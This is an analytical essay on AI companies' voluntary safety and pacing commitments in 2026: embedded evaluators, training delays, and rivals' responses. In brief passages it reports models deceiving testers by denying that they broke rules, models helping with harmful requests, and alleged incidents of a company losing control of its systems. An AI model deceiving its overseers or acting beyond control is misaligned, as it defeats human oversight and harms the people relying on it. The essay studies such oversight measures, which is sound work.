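Mint, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately negotiating a legally binding contract to test each other's commercial models for safety problems. Each company would use the other's ordinary API and promise not to keep any data from the tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI had informally tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Both companies had therefore seen that a rival could find embarrassing faults without disaster following. That experience may explain the new talks better than the September essay does.

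The proposed contract covers only models that customers can already use, so it leaves out internal deployment. The parties don't appear to have signed a contract by early December.

### What Anthropic had carried out by December

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-directed improvement, and pacing the frontier. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

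Amodei also listed what Anthropic was already doing on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking piece on a site hostile to the proposal, gives the fullest account of the list. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* confirms many of the main items and adds that the company had held back the full internal deployment of one model. The table's last column is inference.

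| Action | State in early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff at work since October | METR's publications |
| Delay to pretraining of the next model | Under way, from November until January at the earliest | Little beyond the company's filings |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | In force until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse | Which models are on sale |
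| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Announced, with no publicly known use yet | Nothing without access logs |
| Holding back full internal use of one model | Reported by the company | Nothing without access logs |
| Risk assessments before more powerful training runs | Reported by the company | Only what it publishes |
| Security repairs | More than 18,000 problems fixed, by the company's count | Almost nothing |
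| Staff moved to alignment and security | Dozens moved, more than 100 to follow | Almost nothing |

METR's access is the best-documented item. It has already led METR to open its November report with a notice about heavy redactions, which Anthropic's communications staff would be unlikely to write.

The training delay is harder to interpret. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October listing prospectus, which said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Critics accused Amodei of presenting an ordinary missed schedule as restraint. Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders can't judge them without knowing the original schedule and the reasons recorded at the time. A company that wants credit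 for restraint should therefore publish its plan before departing from it.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. The 14-day wait is much shorter, and Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half.

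Osgood would have liked the size of the step better than Häggström does, because Anthropic called it an experiment and said it might lengthen the wait. But Osgood also wanted steps that an adversary could check, and a rival can't see when Anthropic's researchers start using a model.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The price had been volatile since the company's listing eleven days earlier, so a single day's rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. But it does count against the idea that any announced slowdown must hurt the share price.

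### How Google, Meta, xAI and China responded

A rival looking for reciprocity from Google would have found little. Google signed the accord but doesn't appear to have promised employee-like access, and its releases showed no sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November. However, some of the work on those models would have been nearly finished before September, and releases don't show how carefully a company tests.

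Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the other labs that they could police themselves without anyone's permission and without a cartel. After the accord, he called the companies' commitments "a significant positive step". The two statements are consistent because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" to the September essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not limit companies' internal deployment, which is the main concern of a pacing agreement. Beyond signing the accord, xAI doesn't appear to have matched any of Anthropic's steps.

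No Chinese developer seems to have answered either essay with a similar commitment. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese labs released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Those releases are a kind of disclosure, because anyone can study the design of an open model, but they reveal little about how the developer trained it or uses its unreleased models. In September, the Chinese and American governments moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this, but it came out of a state visit by the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, so the essay was hardly the main cause.

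### Who should set the terms

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei probably believes what he writes but objects to letting him design the rules. He argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Bank supervisors have legal authority to work inside banks. Karpf expects that evaluators without such authority will end up like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

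He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around \$400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns the same will probably depend on the industry's money. He would rather see the government use the powers it already has, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively.

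Supporters can point to what Amodei wrote in November, although he wasn't answering Karpf directly. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei asked Congress to make the measures compulsory. He also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and said that obeying the new rules shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the last two points.

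Amodei also gives a reason for companies to act before any law exists. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, disclosure can spread to rivals through the job market even if they don't trust it as a sign of restraint. The only evidence for this is his account, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice just because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

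The November essay answers the charge that Amodei wants only voluntary rules. It doesn't answer Karpf's question about who writes the rules, since a company that would have to obey the law is still proposing its outline. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that a legal duty to publish risk assessments would stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for itself.

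The events of 2026 partly support each side. Anthropic's retreat in February is the kind of revision Karpf predicts. But METR was inside Anthropic 33 days after the first essay, while Illinois won't require independent audits until 2028. Voluntary access seems much easier to defend as a trial for legislators to study than as a reason for them to wait.

### How far the record supports a causal claim

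Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one AI developer responding to another. It came on the same day as the essay and said that OpenAI would adopt the same measure. The essay almost certainly determined the pledge's timing and wording. It is much less certain that the essay caused OpenAI to admit evaluators, because by November the company had also signed the accord and was facing strong political pressure. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its systems.

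Suppose these other pressures gave OpenAI a 60% chance of admitting evaluators by the end of November, and the essay raised it to 90%. Then in only a third of the cases in which OpenAI admitted evaluators, it would not have done so without the essay, since $(0.9-0.6)/0.9$ is one third. If the other pressures alone had given a 20% chance, that share would be more than three-quarters. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the essay may also have contributed to the accord, which would make them even harder to estimate.

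The Hugging Face breach helped cause nearly everything that happened that autumn. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for writing, and it made other companies and the White House more willing to act. Kennedy's speech likewise followed the missile crisis, and Bush's withdrawals followed the coup in Moscow. The historical cases are therefore weak evidence about whether disclosure works without a crisis. They are also a biased sample, because historians are more likely to remember gestures that drew a response than ones that were ignored.

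The content of rivals' replies is more informative than their speed. Safety frameworks and the promise of outside assessment spread, but the pledge to pause did not. Nobody appears to have matched Anthropic's delay to training by early December, though rivals had had only a few days to respond. In arms control, too, the quick replies involved weapons that both sides were glad to lose or a number that an ally could easily publish. This pattern fits the view that going first can lead a rival to reply sooner when the reply requires little sacrifice. It gives little support to the view that going first persuades a rival to accept a serious loss. Better evidence for that view would be a company copying a burdensome practice, such as a long wait before using a new model for research, without pressure from a recent breach or lawsuit.
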